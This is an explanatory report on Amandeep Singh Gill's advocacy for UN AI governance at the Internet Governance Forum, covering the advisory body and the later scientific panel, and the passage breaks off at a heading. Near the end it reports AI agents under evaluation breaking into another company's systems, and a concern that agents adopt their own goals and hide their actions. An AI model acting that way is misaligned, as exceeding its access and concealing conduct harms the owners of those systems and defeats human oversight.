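# Amandeep Singh Gill on AI at the Internet Governance Forum, Kyoto 2023 and Riyadh 2024

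## Who Gill is and what the Internet Governance Forum does

Amandeep Singh Gill is an Indian diplomat who has been the UN Secretary-General's senior official for digital policy since June 2022. Until the end of 2024 his title was Envoy on Technology, and he led the UN's early work on AI governance in that role. The Internet Governance Forum is a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, civil society groups and engineers discuss internet policy without making binding decisions. AI was a leading subject at its meetings in Kyoto in October 2023 and Riyadh in December 2024. In Kyoto, Gill made the case for a UN advisory body on AI. The Riyadh meeting took place three months after UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that includes commitments on AI.

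The envoy and the forum can influence the people who make rules, but cannot make rules themselves. How much that influence matters depends on an old disagreement over whether governments alone should decide the rules.

### From weapons talks to the envoy's office

Gill studied electronics, joined India's diplomatic service in 1992 and worked on disarmament and strategic technologies. His doctorate from King's College London was on nuclear learning in multilateral forums, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology*. He was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 2016 to 2018. In 2017 and 2018 he also chaired a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which are, roughly, weapons that can choose and attack targets without a person directing them.

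More than 80 states took part in the 2018 talks. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists ten possible guiding principles. One is that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use a weapon, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. Delegations proposed four kinds of option for what to do next, from a new treaty to no further legal measures, and chose none. When the United Nations announced Gill's appointment as envoy, it credited him with helping to secure consensus recommendations on "regulating" AI in such weapons. "Regulating" overstates the result, because states affirmed the principles only "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

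Gill next became executive director of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation (2018–2019), which advised the Secretary-General, António Guterres, on how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology. He then ran a research project on digital health and AI in Geneva. In 2020 he joined the 24 experts who drafted a recommendation on the ethics of AI for UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture (India Education Diary, *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel*).

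The digital cooperation panel, whose secretariat Gill had run, suggested the post of technology envoy that he later held. Its 2019 report described an envoy who would spot problems early, coordinate lightly and support norms that other bodies had agreed. Guterres took up the suggestion. According to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, the envoy was to advise the UN's leadership on trends in technology and be the first point of contact for governments, companies and civil society. The office could not bind governments or companies, but it could bring people together, draft proposals and coordinate the UN agencies that work on digital matters, each of which kept its own mandate.

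In the compact, governments asked for an office to succeed the envoy's office and take over its activities and resources. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10* reproduces the request. The General Assembly agreed on 24 December 2024, five days after the Riyadh forum closed. On 1 January 2025, the envoy's office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and Gill became Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies (UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, 2025). He therefore held his earlier title during both the Kyoto and Riyadh forums.

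The new office has a firmer basis because the General Assembly established it, but it does the same kind of work. *Who we are*, from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, lists its five tasks as advising, advocating, facilitating dialogue, coordinating and supporting the compact. In February 2026, Guterres and Gill told journalists that they had 40 names for the new scientific panel on AI and that the names would go to the General Assembly (UN News, 2026). They could prepare the list, but the appointments were up to the member states.

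Gill still held the post on 21 September 2026, when he appeared under the new title in the programme of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026). The Secretary-General appoints the envoy, and a new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027.

### A meeting without votes

Governments created the forum at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit that ended in Tunis in November 2005. In the closing text, the Tunis Agenda, they asked the Secretary-General to convene a forum for policy dialogue and gave it twelve tasks. Most involve discussing or sharing information, such as debating public policy, exchanging good practice, advising, identifying emerging issues and publishing proceedings. The forum may also make recommendations "where appropriate". Under paragraph 77, its process is non-binding. It has no oversight function,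 does not replace existing organisations, and plays no part in the technical running of the internet.

The first meeting took place in Athens in the autumn of 2006, and a different government has usually hosted each year since. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs runs the small secretariat. The Secretary-General appoints both the Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which draws up the programme, and the Leadership Panel, which has advised on strategy since 2022. The forum's mandate was still temporary at the time of the Kyoto and Riyadh meetings. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024 Summary* (2024), the General Assembly extended it for ten years in 2015, leaving the forum's future to be decided at WSIS+20, the UN's 2025 review of the original summit.

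A single meeting holds hundreds of sessions (307 in Riyadh), which vary a good deal in standing. The high-level leaders track is the most ceremonial. It is tied to the agreement each host country signs with the UN, and its speakers are ministers, agency heads and chief executives. Guterres's remarks at the opening in Kyoto, where he said he was appointing the advisory body, were part of the Internet Governance Forum's *High Level Leaders Session on AI* (2023).

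The Multistakeholder Advisory Group organises the main sessions and chooses a few broad subjects for them. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF types of sessions*, main sessions get the largest room available and usually interpretation, though other sessions run at the same time. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Main Session on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists a 90-minute session in the plenary room, with speakers from government, a university, the AI company OpenAI, civil society and the engineers' association IEEE, but does not list Gill as a speaker.

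Open forums are smaller than main sessions and give governments and international organisations a slot to present their own work. Gill spoke about the advisory body in one of these on the same day as the main session. The Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum 78 AI regulation and governance at the multilateral level* (2023) lasted an hour, in a workshop room. UN bodies organised it, and the two speakers on the published programme, Gill and UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos, were UN officials. A Microsoft representative and a civil society speaker joined them on the day. Gill briefed the audience on work in progress, and they had no decision to make about it.

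### Who decides, and who only speaks

Governance is multilateral when governments alone decide, as in the weapons talks that Gill chaired. States adopted their report by consensus, so a single objection could block any sentence in it. More than two dozen non-governmental organisations attended, and some spoke. One of those attending was the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons. According to its account of the April 2018 session (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018), campaigners questioned the Chinese delegation and learned that China supported a ban on using such weapons, though not on developing or producing them. But the campaigners had no vote when France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any move to negotiate new law. More than eight years later, Guterres was still urging states to open negotiations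 on a binding instrument, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Multistakeholder governance involves governments, business, civil society and technical experts together, in principle on an equal footing. The forum sets its programme this way, through an advisory group with members from all of these groups, in which a government's representative is one member among others. However, the Secretary-General chooses the members, and they decide only what the forum will discuss.

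The footing is equal only in principle, because governments never quite granted it in the forum's founding text. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, keeps a working draft from before the Tunis summit. In that draft, the forum was to be "multilateral, democratic and transparent", with governments, businesses and civil society taking part "on an equal footing". In the final version, the World Summit on the Information Society's Tunis Agenda, negotiators added "multi-stakeholder" and removed the equal footing from that passage. The phrase still appears four paragraphs earlier, where it describes governments' standing relative to one another. The agenda leaves governments to develop public policy "in consultation with all stakeholders". Supporters of a multilateral forum and supporters of a multistakeholder one can each quote the agenda, and the forum describes itself as both.

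Much UN work on AI mixes the two. Independent experts, including Gill, wrote a first draft of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2020. Governments then took over. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) describes an intergovernmental meeting of about 300 participants representing 102 member states, along with 49 observers. The member states adopted the final text later that year. According to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, Ramos told the Kyoto audience that Gill had been one of the major contributors. He may well have been, but governments were free to rewrite the draft he worked on.

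Choosing between the governance models is harder for AI than it was for the internet's address system or for spam. Private companies, which are not UN members, build the leading AI systems, and including them in a discussion does not bind them to anything. Governments can bind them by writing their agreements into national law, but governments that negotiate alone may misjudge the technology or overlook the people it harms. In his speech to the Security Council in November 2026, Guterres leaned towards governments. Xinhua quotes his call for states to work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, and for accountability that extends to companies. Under that plan, companies would mainly be held to account rather than take part as equals.

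Fairness is another argument for the multilateral model. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, is concerned that some countries may never get a fair chance to build their own digital technology. These countries have no large AI companies to send to a multistakeholder panel, but each has one vote in the General Assembly, the same as the United States or China. Non-governmental participants are not a single bloc, either. Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office, who moderated Gill's session in Kyoto, pointed out that a small number of companies already have enormous influence over AI. In her view, civil society groups find more commitment to their general participation than to their effective engagement. Adding "stakeholders" can therefore strengthen the companies most, depending on who gets in and on what terms.

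In September 2026, governments and companies still had no consensus on the risks of AI, the safeguards it needs or who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

### How far to trust the transcripts

Most of what Gill is known to have said at the forum comes from live captions, which captioners or software produce as people speak and the forum then posts on its website. Each Kyoto transcript carries a notice that it may be incomplete or inaccurate and is not an authoritative record. The Internet Governance Forum's transcript of the open forum contains several errors. It has Gill talking about the Secretary-General's "disposal" where he said "proposal", and it turns the UN's "AI for Good" meetings into "AI focal meetings". It also garbles a statement about the advisory body's powers, saying the body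 would make recommendations "to comments" where Gill said "to governments".

A reader can correct these slips using a second transcript from Digital Watch, which reports on internet policy with automated tools. Its page has the title of a different session, Digital Watch's *DC-Sustainability Data, Access & Transparency* (2023), but the speakers and words are plainly those of the open forum. Both transcripts have Gill referring to "ongoing initiators", almost certainly a mistake for "initiatives", so agreement between them does not prove that a word is right. The summary above the Digital Watch transcript is even riskier to rely on because a language model wrote it. The summary describes the advisory body as a body "to govern" AI practices, but in the transcript Gill says that it would review governance arrangements and offer recommendations, which is a much weaker role.

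The forum's captions also attribute some remarks to the wrong person. They label Ramos's remarks "Laura Goodwin" and put a colleague's name on the opening words of Moritz Fromageot, who is from the envoy's office. Gill left before the audience asked its questions, and a member of his staff answered in his place. The captions give this man's first name as Quinton and his employer as the "Tech Enjoy office". His answers about human rights and development may reflect the office's thinking, but they are not statements by Gill.

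The forum's edited documents need checking too. In the foreword to the Riyadh summary, the Saudi hosts thank 11,000 in-person participants from 170 countries. The Internet Governance Forum's own figures, on the next page, are 7,343 people on site from 144 countries and 11,749 registrations overall. According to the same document, the prime minister of Japan opened the Riyadh meeting. That sentence looks like it was left over from the previous year's Kyoto summary.

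## Kyoto, October 2023: the case for a UN advisory body on AI

Transcripts show Gill speaking about AI at three sessions in Kyoto. The earliest was a civil society event on Sunday 8 October, the day before the opening ceremony. The event's programme, *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023), published by the Indian digital policy NGO IT for Change, lists Gill first among the speakers, with six minutes each. On Tuesday 10 October he was on the panel of a main session about the Global Digital Compact, held in the plenary room from 11:00 to 12:30 Kyoto time according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Main Session on GDC* (2023). At 13:30 he opened the open forum on AI. He gave his fullest account of the advisory body there, but he had been more ambitious about it on the Sunday.

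Gill is not listed as taking part in the high-level AI panel, which followed the opening ceremony on Monday 9 October, or in the next day's main session on AI. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 High Level Session V on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists Japanese Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, executives from Google and Meta, and the head of the ITU among the panel's speakers, but not Gill. The forum's *IGF 2023 High-Level Track* (2023) includes a profile of him without naming a session, and its *IGF 2023 High Level Session III* (2023), on WSIS+20, does not list him.

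### A body that had not yet met

Gill began the open forum with a policy brief on the compact. Guterres had launched the brief on 5 June 2023, and in it he proposed a multistakeholder group that would meet regularly, review AI governance arrangements around the world and recommend ways to align them with human rights, the rule of law and the common good. He repeated the proposal in July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI. When Gill spoke in Kyoto, Guterres was still putting the group together.

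Governments nominated experts to the UN Secretariat, and an open call brought in other names. There were about 1,800 nominations in total, which Gill found "very satisfying" and took as a sign that the proposal was well judged. The total shows that many people wanted a seat, or wanted someone they knew to have one, but not whether governments and companies would act on the group's advice. Gill did not say how many nominations had come from governments or from each region.

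Guterres wanted an interim report by the end of 2023, less than twelve weeks after Gill spoke, because governments were due to resume work on the compact early in 2024 and then negotiate its text. Gill said there would be time after the interim report to consult more widely, including with the G7, UNESCO and the ITU. Negotiators would therefore get the first findings before the body had heard from many of the organisations already working on AI.

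At the session on the compact, Gill said that the digital field already had plenty of principles and that the compact could add commitments and a way to follow them up, according to the session transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023* (2023). Earlier, on the Sunday, he had made AI the test of the whole compact. In the captions published as the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Day 0 Event 79 A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023), Gill calls AI the "best case" for what the UN was building. He almost certainly said "test case", because he went on to say that if the planned arrangements could not handle AI, "it's not working".

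### The G7's head start

Smaller groups were already working on AI when the UN entered the field. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, had begun its own talks, called the Hiroshima process. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 High-Level Sessions* (2023) shows that the organisers planned to introduce these talks at the high-level AI panel. Kishida told the panel that he had proposed the process at the G7 summit in Hiroshima and that the leaders had asked their ministers for results within the year. According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, by the end of 2023 the ministers were to produce guiding principles for everyone involved with AI. More urgently, they were working on principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems, in time for an online G7 summit that autumn.

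Kishida promised to draw on opinions from outside the G7 and said the results would help the whole international community, including the Global South. Outsiders could give their views, but the seven governments kept control of the drafting. According to the Internet Governance Forum's summary, the panel's participants supported the process, though the discussion included a suggestion to involve more countries from outside the G7 and more private companies. The summary also records concern that only a few countries or companies were developing large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

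At the open forum, Gill described the conversations in smaller groups such as the G7 as "essential building blocks". He then argued that if AI concerns all humanity, all humanity needs to take part in the discussion, and that the United Nations, as the universal forum, is the place for it.

On the Sunday, Gill had said more directly that countries outside the Hiroshima process, the coming UK summit on AI and the Global Partnership on AI (the captions have "GPay") needed a space where they too could shape the rules. He listed questions for the advisory body to take up there, including where existing governance had gaps and whether the body could help build a scientific consensus on the risks, "almost IPCC-like". The IPCC is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. He also asked whether an institution, or a network of them, should have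 a role in governing AI internationally.

### Neutral about risks, sober about benefits

Gill's other argument for the advisory body was that talk about AI risk "can often be political", or economic interests can drive it. He wanted experts from many fields to assess the risks independently and report to the whole world. Gill accused nobody, but the worry is reasonable, because an AI developer can gain by playing down a risk that would bring regulation, and a large developer can gain by stressing a risk whose remedy would burden smaller rivals.

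However, a universal forum is not necessarily neutral. When 193 governments meet, they bring their rivalries and whatever positions their companies have persuaded them to defend. The advisory body's neutrality would depend on whom Guterres chose and whether governments then interfered with its members. The case for a UN expert group is therefore partly an argument for keeping the experts somewhat independent of the UN's member states.

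Gill asked for the same sober treatment of AI's benefits, and of what countries would need to get them. He was thinking of the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set for 2030. On the Sunday he said that the world was on course to meet only 15 per cent of them, and that bringing the remaining 2.6 to 2.7 billion people online would not be enough to meet the rest. A body that studied only the dangers of AI would not have addressed the concerns of a government with few AI companies and many people offline.

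Gill said that once both risks and benefits had been assessed, responses could include international agreements, national or regional laws, and regulation by companies themselves or jointly with governments. On the Sunday he mentioned the European Union's AI Act and a bill before Brazil's parliament as examples of laws already on the way, and asked what "international level orchestration" could be put in place. "Orchestration" suggests coordinating such laws rather than placing a UN regulator above them.

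### Does a worldwide problem need a UN forum?

Nobody on the open forum's panel disputed that AI crosses borders, but that does not settle which body should host the discussion, even within the UN. The main session on AI began 45 minutes after the open forum ended. Its organisers also wanted a central place to discuss, shape and review AI policy, and they wanted it to be the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) itself. According to the IGF's session page, they asked how the IGF could act as an intermediary in creating a global framework, and they wanted principles to end up as binding rules. A small expert group is better suited to writing an assessment, but the IGF already had the mixed membership that Gill wanted to attract.

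Gill made his best practical argument for pulling the work together at the session on the compact. He said that more than 160 countries have small delegations and should not have to run from forum to forum to work out a common view on digital policy. Raúl Echeberría, who spoke for the private sector, also said that small countries, and groups without much money, struggle to attend several processes. But he concluded that governments should be very careful about creating new bureaucracies and should strengthen the existing forum instead. Both were right about the burden, but whether a new body lightens it depends on whether any of the old meetings stop, and Gill did not propose closing one. He rejected the charge that the UN was centralising everything in New York, saying that it wanted to bring the results of different forums together.

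Gbenga Sesan, who runs the African digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, recalled someone at the opening ceremony complaining to him that the AI panel had no diversity. (The two transcripts of the open forum call him "Benga" and "Bengus Hassan".) The complaint was overstated, since the official list includes speakers from Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and the Philippines, but it has nobody from an African government or organisation. Sesan's larger point was about AI systems themselves, a problem that a bigger meeting cannot fix. At a demonstration of one project, an AI system analysed the speech of Sesan, who is Nigerian, and identified him as very angry and from the wrong continent. By his account, one country was already using the project to decide whom to arrest over prank calls.

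Sesan wanted diversity in modelling and research as well as on panels. Giving Nigeria a seat at a UN forum does not change which recordings developers use to train a speech system, or who tests it. He also warned that some governments had used data protection law to gain control instead of setting standards that they would follow themselves. If he is right, including more governments does not always better protect the people they govern.

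Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO thought most of the work belonged at national level. She wanted developers to assess how major AI systems would affect ethics and human rights before releasing them, which she said had not happened with ChatGPT. UNESCO had designed such an assessment, and she said 40 countries were putting its recommendation on AI ethics into practice. But governments had to enforce the law and make sure that people could get compensation for harm. Ramos wanted international cooperation because incompatible national rules would undermine that work. Her view fits Gill's idea of orchestration, but it would not involve the advisory body directly in decisions to delay a product.

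Owen Larter of Microsoft (misspelled "Lashingner" in the forum's captions) welcomed the advisory body and offered two models. One was the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency through which nearly every country helps develop safety standards that national governments then apply. The other was the IPCC, which he praised for building an evidence-based consensus on climate risks and explaining it to the public. Gill's proposal was much more like the IPCC, since the advisory body would assess and recommend. But both models are permanent organisations whose members are governments, whereas Guterres was appointing a temporary group of individuals. Governments had no obligation to adopt its recommendations.

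Larter also wanted public access to computing power, data and models, so that researchers around the world could study AI systems. That would support the neutrality Gill wanted, because an independent panel can check little if companies hold most of the evidence. Microsoft had its own interest in the outcome, because compatible rules save money for a company that sells the same AI products in many countries.

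Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office agreed that the problem was global, but doubted that a treaty was the right remedy. She said it would take too long and would be out of date by the time it was ready. She preferred to build piece by piece, starting with an authoritative body to monitor AI and report incidents, then adding guidance and help for governments that wanted to apply it. The UN could do these things under its existing framework, though it could not yet make all of them compulsory.

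Hicks also listed work that did not need to wait for any new body. Experts had already recommended limits on mass surveillance. Companies had promised to label AI-generated images, and she wanted those promises to become enforceable. Her points support the advisory body as a source of shared knowledge, but they weaken any suggestion that governments should wait for it to report before acting.

### Speed against inclusion

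Alice Lenna, a Brazilian consultant to the Global Index on Responsible AI, told the panel that speakers throughout the Kyoto meeting were saying AI rules must be global and immediate, yet global rules are among the slowest to make.

Gill had left, so his colleague Quinten (as the Digital Watch transcript spells the name) replied. He argued that "slow may be fast" because an agreement cannot grow from 20 countries to 50 and then to 193 unless all of them want it, so time spent finding out what they want is not wasted. He added that companies might speed up the process, because they want to move between countries without meeting different rules in each.

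As evidence, Quinten cited his office's count of how often the terms "human rights" and "digital divide" appeared in submissions to the compact from political groups of countries. In some submissions from the Global North, "human rights" appeared up to 15 times for every mention of the divide. Some groups from the Global South mentioned the divide several times but never mentioned human rights. The count is a crude measure, since a government can care about a right without using the phrase, but it suggests that the two sides were coming to the talks with different priorities.

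His solution was to take human rights as a whole. Articles 22 to 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights cover work, pay, education and living standards, and he thought every country could support AI governance that took these rights seriously. He wanted the discussion to include taxes, trade, intellectual property and subsidies as well as regulation. He said office software might help workers in the West, but asked how it would "put bread on the table" elsewhere.

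This explains well why poorer countries might stay away from talks that deal only with safety and civil liberties. It is less convincing on speed, because Quinten gave no example of a slow global negotiation that had overtaken a quick one among fewer countries, and the G7 expected to finish its code within months. Hicks's plan was more workable because it let governments act on known harms while the wider talks went on.

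### Who would be in the room

The advisory body was to be multistakeholder, but governments would negotiate the compact it was meant to inform. Gill acknowledged this on the Sunday, saying that the process had "an intergovernmental bias". Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a retired professor whom the captions call "Klinegesser", asked how the UN would make sure that other contributions had any effect, and whether outsiders would be able to enter the negotiating rooms, speak and propose wording. He said that in the consultations so far everybody could say everything, but there was little sign that governments were listening.

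Gill supported having different groups in the room "somehow", and said the diplomats leading the negotiations could meet them between sessions. He also advised campaigners to lobby their own governments. None of this gave the groups a right to speak or propose text. When Luca Belli, a Brazilian law professor, asked about safeguards against powerful parties with an interest in sabotaging the compact, Gill said only that "the good have to be more active".

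He faced the same complaint two days later. Valeria Betancourt of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, said that organisations like hers were not getting timely information and did not know how the UN would use their contributions. Gill replied that more than 7,000 entities had contributed, despite his small team and budget. Jordan Carter, speaking from the floor, urged governments to move "from consulting us to involving us", and the audience applauded. Gill pointed to talks on cybercrime, chemicals and autonomous weapons, where negotiators had found ways to bring in outsiders, but admitted nobody had "the perfect answer".

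IISD's *Internet Governance Forum Pivots to Global Digital Compact* (2023) reported that the outcomes of the Kyoto meeting would "provide a framework" for the compact. Gill promised less, telling the audience that the forum would be "informing the negotiation phase" from Kyoto onwards.

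## What the advisory body produced, and the scientific panel that followed

Guterres announced the advisory body on 26 October 2023, sixteen days after Gill described it at the open forum in Kyoto. It had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity for 12 months, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

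Gill, who had argued for the advisory body, was also a member. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people, and he is the only one without a country beside his name. The office he led also housed the body's secretariat, according to a copy of the UN's announcement on the blog Stephen's Lighthouse. These overlapping roles may be unremarkable for a group advising the Secretary-General, but they left little distance between the experts and the UN.

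Five members worked for technology companies: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Others were serving officials, including a minister from the United Arab Emirates, and the rest were mostly academics and people from non-profit groups. Gill had wanted this mixture, though it meant that some of the people advising on AI governance worked for companies that governments might want to regulate.

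### Seven recommendations

Digital Policy Alert's *Launch of AI Advisory Body for international governance of artificial intelligence* lists three tasks that Guterres gave the members: building a scientific consensus on risks, helping to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, and strengthening international cooperation. The members published an interim report on schedule in December 2023, in which they agreed that the world had a "global governance deficit" on AI and set out five principles. AI governance should include and benefit everyone, serve the public interest, develop in step with rules on data, be universal and open to many kinds of participant, and rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the development goals. Few governments would reject these principles, and the harder choices about institutions came later.

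The members then consulted more widely, as Gill had said they would. More than 500 experts joined 18 detailed discussions, and over 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent written submissions. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024, three days before governments adopted the compact.

Its best-known finding is that seven countries had joined all seven of the AI initiatives it examined outside the UN, while 118 had joined none. The initiatives included a G7 statement and the declaration from the UK summit, and the 118 countries included 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group. These figures quantified Gill's complaint in Kyoto about countries left out of the smaller talks. The sample makes the gap look wider, since it leaves out regional agreements and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics but includes the G7 statement,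 which other countries had no chance to sign.

The members made seven recommendations. Governments acted on two of them in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

| Recommendation | What it would do | In the 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on AI for development, and extra reports on new risks | Taken up, with a yearly report and optional briefs |
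| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and other groups together twice a year to compare rules, share information on serious AI incidents and discuss the panel's reports | Taken up, but once a year and with no mention of incidents |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI systems, and find gaps | Absent |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs | No network, only a topic for discussion and encouragement to UN agencies |
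| Global fund for AI | Help countries that cannot afford computing power, data sets and testing tools | Absent |
| Global data framework | Set common principles for AI training data, and write model agreements for sharing it | Absent, though open data is a topic for discussion |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other bodies, reach out to companies and civil society, and advise the Secretary-General | No new office, only staff support "within existing resources" |

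Governments kept the two proposals that produce reports and meetings but left out the fund, which would have needed substantial money and mattered most to countries without computing power. According to the advisory body, none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. A UN-backed fund was still a proposal in 2026, when Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticised the idea as insufficient.

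The advisory body also considered recommending an international AI agency that could monitor companies and enforce rules. It decided against this because nobody had yet made the case for such powers and governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. But the members warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, any response might come too late. That warning supports preparing an agency before there is demand for one, though the members did not recommend this.

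### How the scientific panel works

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under it, the Secretary-General publishes criteria, invites applications, gives "due consideration" to government nominees, and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly then appoints for three years. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees cannot serve, so Gill could not sit on this panel as he had on the advisory body.

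The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel reviews existing research and does not carry out its own experiments. Each year it must produce one report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It could tell governments how well a safeguard works, for example, but not which law to pass. It may also publish shorter briefs when it sees a need. It cannot cover military AI, including autonomous weapons, on which Gill once chaired talks.

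The panel's findings are not binding. Its members are individuals without authority over any state, and the resolution does not oblige governments to act on a report or reply to it. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate when it reviews the compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. The first members' terms run until February 2029, so governments could decide the panel's future while those members are still serving.

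### Who chose the members, and who objected

Guterres argued that the panel would let all member states, whatever their technical capacity, "engage on an equal footing", as AP (2026) reported. A government with no AI laboratory can hardly check what foreign companies tell it. It has more reason to trust experts it helped to appoint than experts chosen by the countries where those companies are based. The appointments were also broad, with eight of the 40 members from African countries.

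However, a member's nationality is an imperfect guide to whose experience they bring. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian who works for Microsoft. His membership adds to the panel's geographical breadth, but also to the number of members employed by technology companies.

Guterres picked the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and Gill's office, according to the Inquirer. When the list reached the General Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 states voted in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

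The US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle new technology. This misdescribes the panel, which cannot regulate anything. The United States also said it would not "cede authority" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection was "nontransparent".

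The complaint about selection is stronger. The resolution required published criteria, but it did not require Guterres to explain why he chose one candidate over another, and three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. Still, an open call with limits on nationality makes it hard for any one government to pack the panel. The United States and China each have two members, the most the rules allow.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee. Its representative said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Because the General Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not reject one name without rejecting the other 39. Voting this way stops governments from removing individual experts they dislike, but it can also let a doubtful choice through.

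The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a different design, with a committee of experts who had no direct ties to industry or government. A separate advisory council would approve its members and, in the version that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) submitted to the UN, could review the annual report. This would have dealt with objections like Ukraine's at the start. But a council that could review the report could also put pressure on its authors, and a committee without company staff would know less about systems that companies keep largely to themselves. The Oxford group addressed the second problem by letting up to three people with industry ties join each working group.

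### What the panel had published by late 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report's central warning, according to its page, is that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth in AI's capabilities. Governments therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma: they need evidence to act well, but if they wait for firm proof they may miss their chance to respond.

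According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. The panel also found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, but little evidence about how well they work. It could not say whether AI's gains on particular tasks would lead to growth across whole economies, or how AI would affect jobs.

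Two briefs followed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first on 21 September. That brief dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its deeper concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of human control.

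On 20 November, the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* announced the second brief, which was about what countries need to benefit from AI. The panel found that countries do not have to build the most advanced models, since AI designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture has already brought documented benefits.

The preliminary report came almost 22 months after the advisory body's recommendation in September 2024, but most of that time went on negotiating the resolution and choosing the members. Once appointed, the experts worked quickly by the standards of such bodies. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN climate panel, the IPCC, takes six to seven years per report cycle and a similar body on biodiversity takes three. Oweke adds that the long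 cycles allow extensive review and that the AI panel's briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel released the September brief as an advance unedited version, which suited an urgent subject but gave other scientists less chance to catch mistakes.

Overlap is harder to dismiss. Bengio is also the lead author of the International AI Safety Report, an earlier and separate review of research on advanced AI. The UN panel's preliminary report lists the 2026 edition of that review twice in its references and cites it for the evidence dilemma. On the risks of the most advanced systems, the panel is to some extent repeating an assessment that governments already have.

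The UN report does cover more ground, including farming, child safety and languages that AI systems handle badly. One of its examples is Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Gbenga Sesan described this kind of failure in Kyoto. However, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel gave much less attention to the harms and inequalities of existing systems than to frontier AI and catastrophic risk. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Virginia Dignum herself sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel.

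### How independent is the assessment?

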